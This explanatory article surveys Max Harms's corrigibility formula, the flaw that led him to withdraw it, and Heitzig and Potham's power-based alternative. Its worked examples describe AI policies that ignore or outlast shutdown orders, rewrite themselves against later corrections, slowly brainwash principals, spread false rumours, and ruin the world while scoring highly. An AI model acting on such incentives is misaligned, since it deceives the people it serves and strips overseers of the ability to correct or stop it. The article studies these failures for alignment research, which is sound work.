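| Wait and do the opposite | 0 | 50 | −50 |

This formula doesn't require tuning a reward for shutdown. If the AI prevents the principal from pressing the shutdown button, or provokes her into pressing it, the result no longer depends on her values, so both actions score zero.

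Shutting down at once also scores below waiting, even if the AI knows that the real principal is 99% likely to want a shutdown. An AI that shuts down before she speaks can't respond if she asks for something else, and the formula gives full weight to a version of her that would. The robot in the off-switch game also waits for a human, but only while it is uncertain about her wishes. Evidence doesn't narrow Q, the distribution from which the formula samples values, because Q doesn't represent the AI's beliefs about its principal. An AI that knows its principal perfectly therefore has the same reason to wait as one that knows nothing about her.

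The AI also has reasons to be actively helpful in its first move. It can give the principal a better way to express her wishes, for example in words, and prepare itself to carry out many different orders. In the ideal case, her action fully reveals her values and the AI is able to bring about any outcome. Harms then simplifies the formula to

power ≈ E[v(best outcome for v)] − E[v(best outcome for v′)]

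The term after the minus sign already worried Harms somewhat in 2024. An AI can raise the score by making the best outcome for one value function terrible according to others. If paperclips were worth −100 instead of 0 to someone who wants a shutdown, and a shutdown were worth −100 to someone who wants paperclips, the power in the first row would double to 100, even though nobody who gets what they want would be better off. Harms wrote that the term needed more thought, and he later found that it leads the formula to reward ruining the world.

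Harms counted the shutdown game as only a partial success. In the original puzzle, the AI does useful work until someone stops it, whereas this AI spends its first move preparing for orders. For it to make paperclips first, the principal must be able to give one order and later another, which requires extending the formula to handle orders given at different times.

### Harms's warnings

*0. CAST* claims that Harms's formula handles the shutdown problem better than other proposals he had seen, but warns that it "almost certainly doesn't actually capture" what he means by corrigibility. A later edit adds that the attempt "failed catastrophically".

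Some of the gaps Harms listed in 2024 concern parts of his verbal definition. The formula has nothing corresponding to "robustly", so it gives no assurance about an AI whose picture of the world is wrong. It also does not specifically reward warning the principal about a result she has not foreseen. It gives no sensible guidance to an AI that believes its principal is dead, and its similarity factor can penalize even a philosophical discussion that changes the principal's mind. Harms expected that there were other problems he had not noticed.

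Harms also thought it would be a serious mistake to put such a formula at the centre of training for a highly capable AI. Nobody could calculate it exactly for a realistic situation, because it requires averaging over possible values, actions and environments, so developers would have to train the AI on an approximation. He preferred to have the AI imitate a carefully chosen set of examples instead, because he trusted people to spot subtle misbehaviour in a concrete story more than he trusted an approximated equation.

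### The 2025 research agenda

Potham and Harms published *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* in June 2025, five months before Harms withdrew the formula. The paper turned the wider plan into a programme of experiments on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI assistants, but reports no results.

One of its proposed training methods uses a formal corrigibility metric, for which it cites Harms. Agents would learn to maximize the metric while interacting with simulated principals. Researchers would then fine-tune language models on records of the successful runs and use the agents' learned estimates of the metric as an additional reward. Harms had warned against something close to this a year earlier. If the metric ranks a bad policy highest, the successful runs will include examples of that policy, and fine-tuning will train the language model to follow it.

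Other methods rely on examples and feedback. Potham and Harms provide short stories for this purpose, each with a verdict. They replace the word "corrigible" with an invented one, "anapartistic", because language models associate the original with ethical reasoning and with balancing the interests of many people. An agent passes if it closes an open refrigerator door and tells its principal, or if it kills a burglar on her orders after warning her that it can't undo the act. It fails if it buys her groceries without being asked, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

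In one story, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes her temporarily less able to correct the agent. The agent could increase her power by secretly drugging her so that she loses the desire to drink, and it expects that she would later approve. Under the formula, only the similarity factor counts against this. The agent in the story also distrusts the plan for reasons the formula leaves out, because the plan is complicated and might shift power from her to the agent. It suggests that she stop drinking, offers her the drug openly, and accepts her refusal.

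After training, the researchers would test whether corrigibility survives in models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Another test would check whether a principal's new order takes priority when it conflicts with their earlier instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest with outside users. The researchers also propose attacks designed to make models resist correction or lock in other values.

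The burglar story shows how much depends on who the principal is. Potham and Harms propose certification and audits for principals, as well as technical limits that would block certain harmful actions regardless of orders. These limits would make the system harder to misuse, but they are hard to reconcile with a plan to give the AI no goal except corrigibility, unless they operate outside the AI. In a later podcast interview with Wilbin, Harms said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

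## The penalty for changing the principal's values, and the problem of time

Harms's formula multiplies the principal's gain in power by a second factor, sim, which falls from 1 towards 0 as her likely values diverge from those she would have if the AI did nothing.

### Why power needs a second factor

An AI that maximizes its principal's power will change her values whenever that makes her more powerful. Her real values never enter into the calculation, so the AI loses nothing by changing them. Harms saw that people might instead conclude from this omission that the AI would have no reason to brainwash anyone.

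Suppose an AI has trained Queen Alice's servants to bring whatever she orders, which raises her power by 19.2 points. She still orders the wrong food 10% of the time. Brain surgery would make her always order her favourite and raise the gain to 26.8, but it might also change what her favourite is. Without surgery, she is equally likely to prefer pizza or cake. The table again uses sim = exp(−KL).

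| | Chance that she prefers pizza | Gain in power | sim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 50% | 19.2 | 1 | 19.2 |
| Surgery with a moderate side effect | 80% | 26.8 | 0.82 | **22.1** |
| Surgery with a strong side effect | 90% | 26.8 | 0.69 | 18.5 |

The second factor deters the AI from the surgery with the strong side effect, but the AI still chooses the other surgery. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a large enough gain in power can outweigh a change in values.

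The factor can also miss a complete change in one person's values. Harms compares the probabilities of those values given only the AI's policy. If surgery turned pizza lovers into cake lovers and cake lovers into pizza lovers, the chance that Alice prefers pizza would still be 50%. Sim would be 1, and the surgery would get the full 26.8 points.

### Teaching, defending and copying

Harms published the formula with two counterexamples to this factor. The first is a conversation about the history of philosophy. Suppose Alice would be 50% likely to care about farm animals if the AI did nothing, and 90% likely after the conversation. The AI loses 31% of its score, even if she is glad to have thought the matter through, so it scores higher by avoiding the subject.

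The second is worse. If Alice changes her mind because of something else the AI did, such as showing her how a farm works, sim falls just as far. The AI can then recover the lost 31% by brainwashing her until she unlearns it.

A commenter added that the factor stops the AI from defending its principal against other manipulators. Suppose a cult would make Alice 90% likely to adopt its creed if the AI did nothing. If the AI keeps the recruiters away and she stays at 50%, sim is only 0.6, even if she asked for protection. Harms agreed, and thought the AI also could not give her a general tool, such as a fortress, that she might use to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, the AI would itself manipulate her into adopting the values the cult would have given her.

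The same commenter asked what the world would look like if the AI did nothing. Harms had reasoned that, over a long period, the principal would switch off the useless AI and build another. If the replacement would gradually change her values, the real AI has a reason to make the same changes itself. This incentive is also self-reinforcing, because an AI that expects others of its kind to brainwash people has more reason to do it too.

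He suggested making the comparison over a much shorter time. The AI would toss a quantum coin every minute, with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for that minute, and the formula would compare Alice's values now with what they would be if the AI had just frozen. An AI could build her a fortress under this rule, because one idle minute would hardly change what she values, however much the fortress protects her over the years.

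The same feature means that slow brainwashing incurs almost no penalty. Raising the chance that Alice prefers pizza from 50% to 90% in one step reduces sim to 0.69. If the AI instead raises it by a tenth of a percentage point each minute, the chance reaches 90% in under seven hours, and sim never falls below 0.99999. Comparing her values over a longer interval would capture the total drift, but it would also bring back the problems of the cult and the replacement AI.

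### Avoiding manipulation without a theory of values

The commenter felt misled by the optimism of Harms's earlier posts. Corrigibility was appealing partly because designers would not have to understand human values first. But if nobody understands values, it is hard to say what counts as manipulating them, and the commenter saw essentially no progress on that problem over the years.

Harms apologized and conceded part of the point, agreeing that an AI following his formula would need at least a rough understanding of what people value to avoid disrupting it. He still thought this was easier than what other approaches require, because the AI could develop that understanding itself and the designers would not have to supply it in advance.

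Seth Herd, whom *0. CAST* thanks for early feedback, proposed a simpler answer. The AI should do what the principal wants now, which probably includes leaving her future values alone. If she wants to hear new arguments but be protected from propaganda, the AI should work out the balance she wants.

Harms replied with an example. On Monday he would like to wake up on Tuesday wanting to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that serves his wishes might do it anyway. A corrigible AI, in his view, follows his instructions and leaves his neurons alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. Herd thought that a person with such mixed feelings has no settled wish, so a good assistant would ask him. Harms objected that a person's confusion about what he wants need not make the AI uncertain. He also asked how to distinguish wishes from orders if the AI may treat a diary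 entry as evidence of what its owner wants.

Harms had no formula for manipulation, so he relied on examples. The commenter warned that a set of examples could mix several ideas of manipulation, and that which one the AI learned would be a matter of luck. Harms accepted that the first set would be a hodgepodge. He proposed starting with a small range of familiar tasks, trying to list every form manipulation could take in them, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers would then gradually extend its permissions. This would make early mistakes less dangerous, but people would still have to recognize manipulation each time they let the AI take on new kinds of tasks.

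### Forcing an easy order

An AI can also manipulate what the principal does without changing her values. In November 2025 the researcher Simon Skade, who posts as Towards_Keeperhood, asked why Harms's AI would not force Alice to order pizza if pizza were the easiest food to provide. As in the dinner example, forcing her to do so would reduce her power to zero.

Harms suspected that someone could prove something similar for weaker pressure, so that any push on her action from the AI would reduce her power. That seems to be false. Suppose Q contains three equally likely value functions:

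- A pizza lover gives pizza 100 and everything else 0.
- A cake lover gives cake 100 and everything else 0.
- A broccoli lover gives broccoli 100, cake 0 and pizza −100.

The kitchen has run out of broccoli and sends pizza to anyone who orders broccoli. The principal's power is then about 22. If the AI spreads a false rumour that the broccoli is poisonous, broccoli lovers order cake instead. They get cake, which is worth 0 to them, rather than pizza, which is worth −100, and power doubles to about 44. Telling them truthfully that there is no broccoli would raise the score by the same amount. Neither factor gives the AI a reason to prefer the truth, because the rumour changes what people believe about broccoli but not how much they like it.

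### Averaging over time

Harms gave the principal separate values, a separate action and a separate environment at each moment t, so that she could give orders at different times. This also lets the AI influence her values after her first action, which the original model ruled out. He kept a single domain, since people can care about the past and the future as well as the present. Her earlier values affect her later ones only through the environment, which includes the state of her brain.

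The simplest score for a policy π over T moments is an average:

average corrigibility(π) = (1/T) Σ empowerment_t(π) × sim(P(V_t | π), P(V_t | π₀))

Here V_t is what she values at moment t.

Suppose an AI has one load of steel. On each of three days, the principal says whether she wants paperclips or staples, and the two are equally likely. By that day's values, the product she wants is worth 100 and the other is worth 0.

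| How the AI uses the steel | Power on day 1 | Power on day 2 | Power on day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the first order | 50 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Follows the latest order | 0 | 0 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Follows the majority | 25 | 25 | 25 | **25** |

The average gives the latest order no extra weight, so earlier orders can outvote it. If the principal asks for paperclips twice and then changes her mind, the AI still makes paperclips. In Harms's own example, the AI best serves the principal's first command by turning everything within reach into paperclips, and no number of later retractions cancels that command. He was unsure whether to call this a curse. It also means that an order to make the world good would still hold if a brain tumour later impaired the principal's judgement.

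The formula handles shutdown worse. Suppose the AI could serve its principal for 100 days, giving her 50 points of power on each day it acts on her orders and none while it is off. She is certain to order a permanent shutdown on day ten. An AI that obeys averages 5 points a day over the 100 days. An AI that ignores the shutdown order loses at most that day's 50 points, so it averages at least 49.5. Evidence that she will never want the AI turned back on makes no difference, because the formula gives her future selves values sampled from Q. For the same reason, the AI may refuse to spend resources that some future self might want.

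Harms thought that binding early commands, refusing shutdown and copying the brainwashing of a replacement AI were each reason enough to reject a policy.

### Giving the present more weight

His repair was to count the present more than the past and future. A policy covers every moment, so he first had to define what "the present" means for a policy. He observed that a real machine doesn't know the time directly and must work it out from clocks and memories. He therefore required the AI to behave the same way at any two moments it can't tell apart. Each moment's score then counts in proportion to the probability the AI assigns to that moment being the present.

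An AI that is certain of the date cares only about today's principal. In the steel example, it follows the latest order on day three, and in the 100-day example, it has a reason to shut down on day ten.

Harms speculated that spreading a little weight over nearby moments might make the AI check with its principal before acting, though he called this wishful thinking. Even a little weight on later moments may make the AI ignore a shutdown order. Suppose the principal might want any of ten things each day, including a permanent shutdown, and Q treats all ten as equally likely. Getting her wish is worth 100 and anything else is worth 0. An AI that obeys every order gives her 90 points of power, and one that ignores only shutdown orders gives her 81. Obeying shutdown orders therefore adds 9 points to today's score. But if she is certain to give such an order, obeying it removes 90 points from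 every later day. If the remaining weight falls on later days, the AI obeys only when today has more than about 91% of the total. With 1,000 possible wishes, today needs more than 99.9%.

Towards_Keeperhood raised a different problem with an AI that cares only about the present. Its goal is to serve the principal as she is now, so that goal will change as she does. The AI could treat this change as losing its current goal, and rewrite itself so that it never listens to her later selves.

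Harms first answered from intuition that a corrigible AI that noticed this would ask its principal whether she considered it a flaw, and would leave things as they were if she already knew. He then reasoned from the formula that when only one moment counts, everything later is part of the outcome that the principal's order can influence. The AI will therefore rewrite itself if her order expresses a wish that it stay loyal to her present self, but not if the order expresses a wish that it keep listening to her. What an order expresses depends on which of the sampled value functions would lead someone to give it. Harms agreed that there is a problem if almost everyone in the sample who says "make paperclips" cares only about paperclips.

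The required share depends on the stakes. Suppose those who care only about paperclips value a permanently locked-in AI at 100 and one that still accepts new orders at 80. Others who give the same order value the locked-in AI at 0 and the correctable one at 100. Counting only the first term of the power formula, the AI locks itself in if the first group makes up more than five-sixths of those who give the order. Q gives the first group more weight, because caring only about paperclips is about as simple as a value function can be. The calculation doesn't use the real principal's own values, even though she may belong to the second group.

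Towards_Keeperhood accepted the reply but still had some doubt that anyone could train a competitive AI with only short-term goals. He then asked about the case in the original shutdown game, where the principal gives the AI a task and tells it to stop while it is working. Harms began an answer that grew long and mathematical. While working through a toy problem at Towards_Keeperhood's request, he found the flaw that led him to withdraw the formula.

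## How ruining the world outscores obedience under Harms's formula

The flaw Harms found in November 2025 appears even when the principal gives a single order, and it doesn't depend on timing or on any change in the principal's values. Shortly before Harms found it, Towards_Keeperhood had told him that the single-step case looked fine and had moved on to the case with several orders.

### Telling real orders from imagined ones

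Harms's formula compares two averages over pairs of value functions, v and v′, drawn from Q. Both averages use v to score the outcome. They differ only in the order the person gives, which follows v in the first average and v′ in the second. Everything else about her follows v′ in both.

Harms returned to the ideal case, where an order fully reveals the values behind it and the AI can bring about any outcome. The AI's behaviour is then a rule, f, with two inputs. The first is the set of values it reads from the person herself, and the second is the set it reads from her order. The formula becomes

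power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

In 2024, Harms expected the best rule to be plain obedience, which uses only the second input. Obedience maximizes the first average. In the second average both inputs are v′, so the AI knows nothing about v, and he thought it could do little to make the outcome bad according to v in particular. Any attempt would also risk lowering the first average. He concluded that the AI would do just as well if it could not see the principal's values.

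He had overlooked that the AI can compare its two inputs. They always match in the second average, and they usually differ in the first. The AI can therefore follow a rule with two parts:

1. If the order doesn't match the person's values, carry it out.
2. If it does match, make the world as bad as possible according to as much of Q as possible.

The AI doesn't need to know v for the second part, because some outcomes are bad by almost any values. Ruining the world also doesn't lower its score. In a few of the cases in the first average, v and v′ are the same, so the AI ruins the world for the person it should be serving. But the same outcome appears on both sides of the minus sign and cancels. In all the other cases, the ruin only lowers the average that the formula subtracts.

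Orders that conflict with a person's values are common in the calculation, because the formula swaps in other values at random. They are rare in life because a real person's orders come from her own values, so a deployed AI would nearly always apply the second part of the rule. If she misspoke, it would carry out the mistaken order. Harms thought the AI could easily ruin things by making itself incorrigible and then turning as much of the universe as it could into garbage. He added that it might torture people and try to torture aliens too.

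### A case with three drinks

Harms gave no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose Q contains three equally likely value functions, which belong to a tea drinker, a coffee drinker and a juice drinker. Each gives 1 to getting her favourite drink, 0 to getting either of the others, and −1 to a ruined world. The ruinous AI behaves as follows:

| What the AI reads from her | She orders tea | She orders coffee | She orders juice |
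|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea | **Ruin** | Coffee | Juice |
| Prefers coffee | Tea | **Ruin** | Juice |
| Prefers juice | Tea | Coffee | **Ruin** |

An obedient AI would serve the order in all nine cells. The first average is then 1, because the order follows the same values used to judge the result. In the second average, the order follows v′, and the drink is the favourite under v one time in three, so the average is 1/3. Obedience scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

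For the ruinous AI, the first average weights all nine cells equally. Six contain the right drink and three contain ruin, which gives (6 − 3)/9 = 1/3. The second average covers only the three diagonal cells, which all contain ruin, so it is −1. The ruinous AI scores 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, twice the obedient AI's score.

No policy can score higher than ruin, because the two sets of values differ in two-thirds of all pairs, and in each of those the gap between the best and worst outcomes is 2. The ratio between ruin's score and obedience's doesn't depend on the number of drinks. With N equally likely value functions of this kind, obedience scores 1 − 1/N and ruin scores double that.

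Ruining the world outscores obedience under Harms's formula, including in the two-value version of the shutdown game, where the formula had seemed to work. Obedience scores 50 in that game, on a scale from −100 to 100. An AI scores 100 if it ruins the world whenever someone asks for what they want, whether that is a shutdown or paperclips.

The principal's own opinion gives her no protection because it cancels out of the score. When a tea drinker orders tea, the outcome enters the first average once, judged by the tea drinker, and the second average three times, judged by the tea, coffee and juice drinkers. After the tea drinker's two judgements cancel, only the other two remain, and they are subtracted. What a real tea drinker gets when she asks for tea therefore affects the score only through how much coffee and juice drinkers would dislike it.

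The ruinous rule can outscore obedience even if the AI often guesses wrong. Suppose it guesses a person's favourite drink correctly with probability r, and its mistakes fall equally on the other two drinks. The ruinous rule then scores 4r/3, which beats obedience when r is above one half, compared with one third for random guessing.

The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the values behind the principal's order, and the ruin comes after she gives the order.

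### Dropping the subtracted average

Harms considered two repairs, and a reader suggested others, including one that halves the subtracted average. The table below applies three of these repairs to the drinks example and adds a policy that always serves a tainted version of the order. The tainted version is worth 0.9 to someone with the values the order expresses and −1 to someone with either of the other two sets of values.

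| Policy | Original formula | No subtraction | Extra counterfactual | Half subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.67 | **1** | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Ruin the world if the order matches her values | **1.33** | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Serve a tainted version of every order | 1.27 | 0.90 | **1.27** | **1.08** |

Harms called it the obvious patch to remove the subtraction and maximize only the first average:

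power′ = E[v(f(v′, v))]

Ruin now costs the AI something and gains it nothing, and obedience gets the highest possible score. The difficulty comes with orders that don't fully reveal what someone wants. The AI then does best by choosing the outcome with the highest average value among the people in Q who might have given that order. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each value function in this average is proportional to

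Q(v) × P(order | v)

Suppose a woman tells the AI to deal with her hedge. Among the sampled people, those who want the hedge removed and those who want it trimmed are equally likely to use those words. Wanting it removed is the simpler wish, so say that Q gives it four times the weight. If the right result counts as 1 and the wrong one as 0, removing the hedge is worth 0.8 and trimming it 0.2. Noticing that this woman has trimmed the hedge every spring for years doesn't raise the AI's score, because in the formula everything about her except her order follows v′, which is unrelated to the values used to judge the result.

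The AI would do better still to ask the principal, since a clear answer raises the value to 1. Harms expected it to keep an incentive of this kind, and to give people ways of expressing themselves precisely. But he worried that if gathering power served most of the sampled value functions, the AI might do so without the principal's permission until she made herself clear.

Without the subtraction, the AI also gets credit for benefits that don't depend on what the principal does. Suppose the kitchen could serve a fourth drink, worth 0.95 to everyone, and people order the wrong drink one time in ten. The original formula scores the fourth drink at zero. Under the repaired formula, the AI serves it and ignores what people say, because obedience averages only 0.9. It would also ignore an order to shut down if it expected that carrying on would suit nearly everyone who might give that order.

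One commenter thought the repaired formula would be fine if developers replaced Q with a learned estimate of the fairly short-term goals that people tend to have. This would help with the hedge, because few real people want their hedges removed. But the developers would have to freeze the estimate after learning it. If the estimate kept changing with the real principal's wishes, the AI could raise its score by changing her wishes to ones that are easy to satisfy, and only the similarity factor would count against that.

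### Making her visible values useless

The ruinous rule works because the AI can compare a person's order with her values. The direct way to prevent this would be to choose the AI's policy using a model in which the AI can't see her values. Harms rejected this because a real AI could see them, and nobody can predict how a policy chosen on a false assumption will behave in the real world. The AI therefore has to have no use for the information even when it has it.

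His second repair tries to achieve this with a third draw from Q, called v*:

power* = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v*, v′))]

The order and the visible values now come from unrelated draws in both averages. A match between them is equally likely in each average, so it no longer gives the AI any information. The ruinous rule therefore scores 4/9, while obedience scores 2/3.

Harms objected that the new formula is even more complicated, keeps the minus sign and doesn't clearly express what it means to have power. The tainted drinks give a stronger reason to reject it. Under this formula, the score of an outcome is its value to the person whose wishes the order expresses, minus its average value to everyone in Q. In the drinks example:

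- Her favourite drink scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.
- Ruin scores −1 − (−1) = 0.
- The tainted drink scores 0.9 − (0.9 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1.27.

The AI therefore gives the tea drinker a slightly worse cup of tea, in a world that it has made unbearable for anyone who would have ordered something else. The tea could be much worse, because any outcome worth more than 0 to the tea drinker and −1 to the others beats her favourite, however many equally likely value functions there are. The real principal would be at risk even if she ordered tea. Q favours simple values, so most of the sampled people who order tea may care about little else, while she also cares about many things that the AI has a reason to spoil.

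Harms had already worried about this possibility in 2024. The ruinous policy goes further than he had in mind, because it doesn't serve even the person who gave the order.

### A reader's suggestions

A reviewer of *0. CAST* expected someone to find a plausible repair and sketched two candidates in a line each. One, which the reviewer said might only seem plausible, halves the subtracted average. It was supposed to stop the AI from ruining the universe, but not from accumulating resources to hand over to its user.

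Halving the average doesn't reliably stop the ruin. With three drinks, the ruinous policy and obedience tie at 5/6. With ten, ruin scores 1.3 and obedience 0.95. More generally, if the formula multiplies the subtracted average by a weight c, the ruinous policy beats obedience whenever

c > 2/(N + 1)

With 200 equally likely value functions, even a weight of 1% is too high. The real principal's judgement no longer cancels completely, but it counts for less as Q covers more kinds of people, and it would count for very little if Q were broad enough to include every simple goal.

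The other candidate subtracts the larger of two quantities instead of the average. The first is what v would get if the action came from other values, as before, and the second is what v would get with "no actions". If "no actions" means that the principal says nothing, the repair fails, because the AI can also ruin the world when she is silent. Both quantities are then −1, and the ruinous policy still scores 4/3.

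The repair is more promising if the baseline is the AI doing nothing, because the AI can't make that baseline worse. If going without a drink is worth 0 to everyone, obedience then scores 2/3 and ruin scores 1/3.

A milder fault remains. Suppose people would rather have the wrong drink than none, so a drink that isn't their favourite is worth 0.5. The table compares an obedient AI with one that serves an order only when the order conflicts with the person's values, and otherwise does nothing.

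| Policy | First average | Larger of the two quantities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Do nothing if the order matches her values | 0.67 | 0 | **0.67** |

The second AI scores twice as much, but in deployment it would almost never do what its principal asked and would ignore most of her corrections. It would be useless, though it would leave the world alone. The reviewer wanted someone to test repairs like these intensively, but didn't know who would do it.

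### Why the flaw went unnoticed

Harms published the formula on 9 June 2024 and withdrew it on 19 November 2025. He said in his own defence that no other researcher who read his work during that time seemed to notice the problem. He also admitted that not many people had checked the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had examined it seriously.

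The mistake is easy to miss if you test the formula only on policies that someone might plausibly want. Harms had compared obedience with mind-reading, forced orders and scrambled values, and his formula ranked obedience highest. Nobody would think of building the ruinous policy, but an AI searching for the highest score would find it because its search would not be limited to policies people might want. In the simplified formula the search is short, since the nine cells of the drinks table can be filled in one at a time.

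Harms concluded that people should not trust his mathematics and should be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of any term representing human values. He also took the episode as very weak evidence that a sign error in an AI's goal could cause suffering on an enormous scale. One commenter suggested publishing more broken proposals, with the motivation and formula first and the flaw hidden, so that researchers could practise finding such errors.

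Another reviewer of *0. CAST* thought that most people underestimated its importance, but had paid little attention to the formula and saw no clear reason why one would matter under current approaches to building AI. Developers mostly train their systems on examples and feedback, so on this view, withdrawing the formula changes little.

The flaw would, however, have mattered to Potham and Harms's plan to train agents on a formal corrigibility metric. With this formula as the metric, the highest-scoring agents would have harmed their simulated principals whenever an order was sincere. The researchers would probably have noticed, since the failure occurs in the ordinary case, but only if the simulation let the agents read their principals' values and gave them something to ruin.

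Before anyone knew of the flaw, Towards_Keeperhood had also argued that a formal account helps even people who train AI on examples, because they need to know what they are aiming for. He quoted a comparison with arithmetic, in which someone who knows that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 but has no general idea of addition would struggle to choose good training examples or to check whether a machine has learned to add.

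### Keeping the goal without the formula

Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. He added warnings to the original posts and apologized to anyone he had misled. He still supports making corrigibility the AI's only goal. He still thinks that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, and that people might recover from narrowly missing it, whereas an AI with almost the right values could be catastrophic.

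The plan had never depended entirely on the formula. Five days before the withdrawal, Shapira published *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a conversation between Harms and Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute. Harms said he didn't know how to define corrigibility mathematically, ten years after the term entered the literature. He still believed it was a single concept, and he proposed checking this by describing situations to many people, or to AI systems, and asking what a perfectly corrigible agent would do. If the answers mostly agreed, that would be strong evidence of a simple underlying concept. Gillen had more trouble seeing a simple core, but he too preferred corrigibility to human values as a target, because it would leave room to correct mistakes.

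Conversations with Gillen and with John Wentworth, who had proposed the two-subagent design, led Harms to two further criticisms of his own plan. He had hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help people to make it fully corrigible, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin. He now thinks progress may be harder than this image suggests, because a small change to an AI's software can make a large difference to its corrigibility, and a small improvement in corrigibility might require an entirely new design. He also expects the signs of trouble to disappear before the trouble does. An engineer who silences a grinding engine can run it to check that it works, but a failed test of a very powerful AI could be irreversible. Harms told Shapira that developers who patch a fault with more training examples may only make it harder to see. The reviewer who cared little for the formula thought this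 last problem was an objection to current training methods, not to corrigibility as a goal.

In 2026, Harms started a fund for other people's work on corrigibility. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* offered prizes for finished work and more than $100,000 in grants, most expected to be between $5,000 and $35,000. A grant that size would pay for something such as a focused project or the computing time to train a medium-sized model. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, the fund received over 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total and awarded $132,000 to eight applicants.

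## Scoring the human's ability to attain many goals

Ram Potham, Harms's co-author on the 2025 research agenda, was also working on a different formula with Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they proposed an AI whose only objective is to increase people's ability to attain whatever goals they might have. They reworked the proposal in August 2026. The objective doesn't mention correction or shutdown, but Heitzig and Potham expect corrigibility to follow from it, because a person can attain more goals with an AI that follows her orders than with one that ignores them.

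Like Harms's formula, this one scores wishes that the real person may not have. But it doesn't subtract what people with other wishes would get, so the AI gains nothing by ruining the world for them.

### One goal, then one person

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which a person has a cup of tea. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal she has. It uses a model of how she would act if she had each goal on a list, and calculates how well she would do. For a goal g and a present state s, her capability C is

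C(s, g) = 1 if s fulfils g

C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended and s doesn't fulfil g

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts for delay. If she has a 90% chance of getting tea in two steps and γ is 0.99, her capability is 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from six axioms. The axioms require, among other things, that capability depend only on the probability of each course of events, be zero exactly when the human can't reach the goal, and be calculated recursively from the capabilities in the next states. They also imply an average over the next states, but leave open whether to transform the values before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest version.

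Her power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

with the sum running over all the goals on the list. The axioms determine almost everything about this formula:

| Axioms | What they force |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which capability. More capability is always better. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them is better. Unreachable goals add nothing. | A sum over goals |
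| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | Each term curves upward |
| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations is better. | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| The powers a person has in two unrelated situations add up. | A logarithm |

A person who can certainly attain any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent ζ to 2, partly for symmetry. If chance alone decides which goal comes true, her capability for each goal is ¼ and her power is log₂(4 × (¼)²), or −2 bits.

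### Many people, and the future

The next layer combines everyone's power into one score, in a way that favours people who have little. In its simplest form, the AI adds up 2^(−I) over all people and takes the negative logarithm. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to zero, which leaves that person no choice. This protection weakens in a larger group. If three people have 1 bit each, reducing one to zero raises the score as long as the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. A stricter setting would require gains for more people before such a trade raised the score.

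The formula has no principal, since everyone counts equally. An order from the AI's owner matters only through its effect on people's power, and the AI may refuse an order that takes power from others. Heitzig and Potham also mention using the score as a limit within which an AI serves a particular principal.

The AI then combines the scores for all future moments into a long-term score, L. This penalizes large swings in power over time and uncertainty about how much power people will have. Finally, the AI chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

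(E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−β)

where the expectation is over the states that may follow a. Suppose one action leads to a state that scores 1 bit more than the state another action leads to. The AI is then 2^β times as likely to choose the better action. With β at 5, that is 32 times as likely.

### Why the AI would take orders

In one of the 2025 examples, an AI can perform task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. The AI has two buttons. If it labels them and commits to obeying, a person who always presses the right one has 1 bit of power. If it performs A without waiting for her choice, her power is 0, because one goal is certain and the other impossible. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. The AI therefore labels the buttons and obeys them. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that an ideal version of the AI does best by committing in advance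 to whatever it would have done anyway, because a person can plan better when she knows how it will react.

The result holds only if she is fairly reliable. If she presses the wrong button more than about 29% of the time, her power with labelled buttons falls below 0, so the AI does better by performing A without asking. This follows from the axiom that favours one certain goal over several uncertain ones.

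The AI can often avoid this by asking for confirmation. Suppose that she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, both when giving an order and when confirming it. The AI can require her to give the same order k times in a row, and starts again if her answers differ. Her capability for each task is

γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

where ε is her error rate. With γ at 0.99, the results are as follows:

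| Times she must give the order | Capability | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | **0.964** | **0.89** |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The AI therefore asks for one order and one confirmation. These two requests reduce the chance that it carries out a mistaken order in any one round from 10% to 1%. A third request would do more harm through delay than good by preventing errors. If the error rate were 1%, the AI would obey immediately. The 2025 version of the calculation gave three requests instead of two because it counted the delay only for failed rounds.

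Both calculations assume that the AI cares only about her current power. If it also cares about her later power, it asks more often, because carrying out an irreversible order ends her ability to choose. This caution is welcome when the order is to demolish a house, but less so when the order is to stop.

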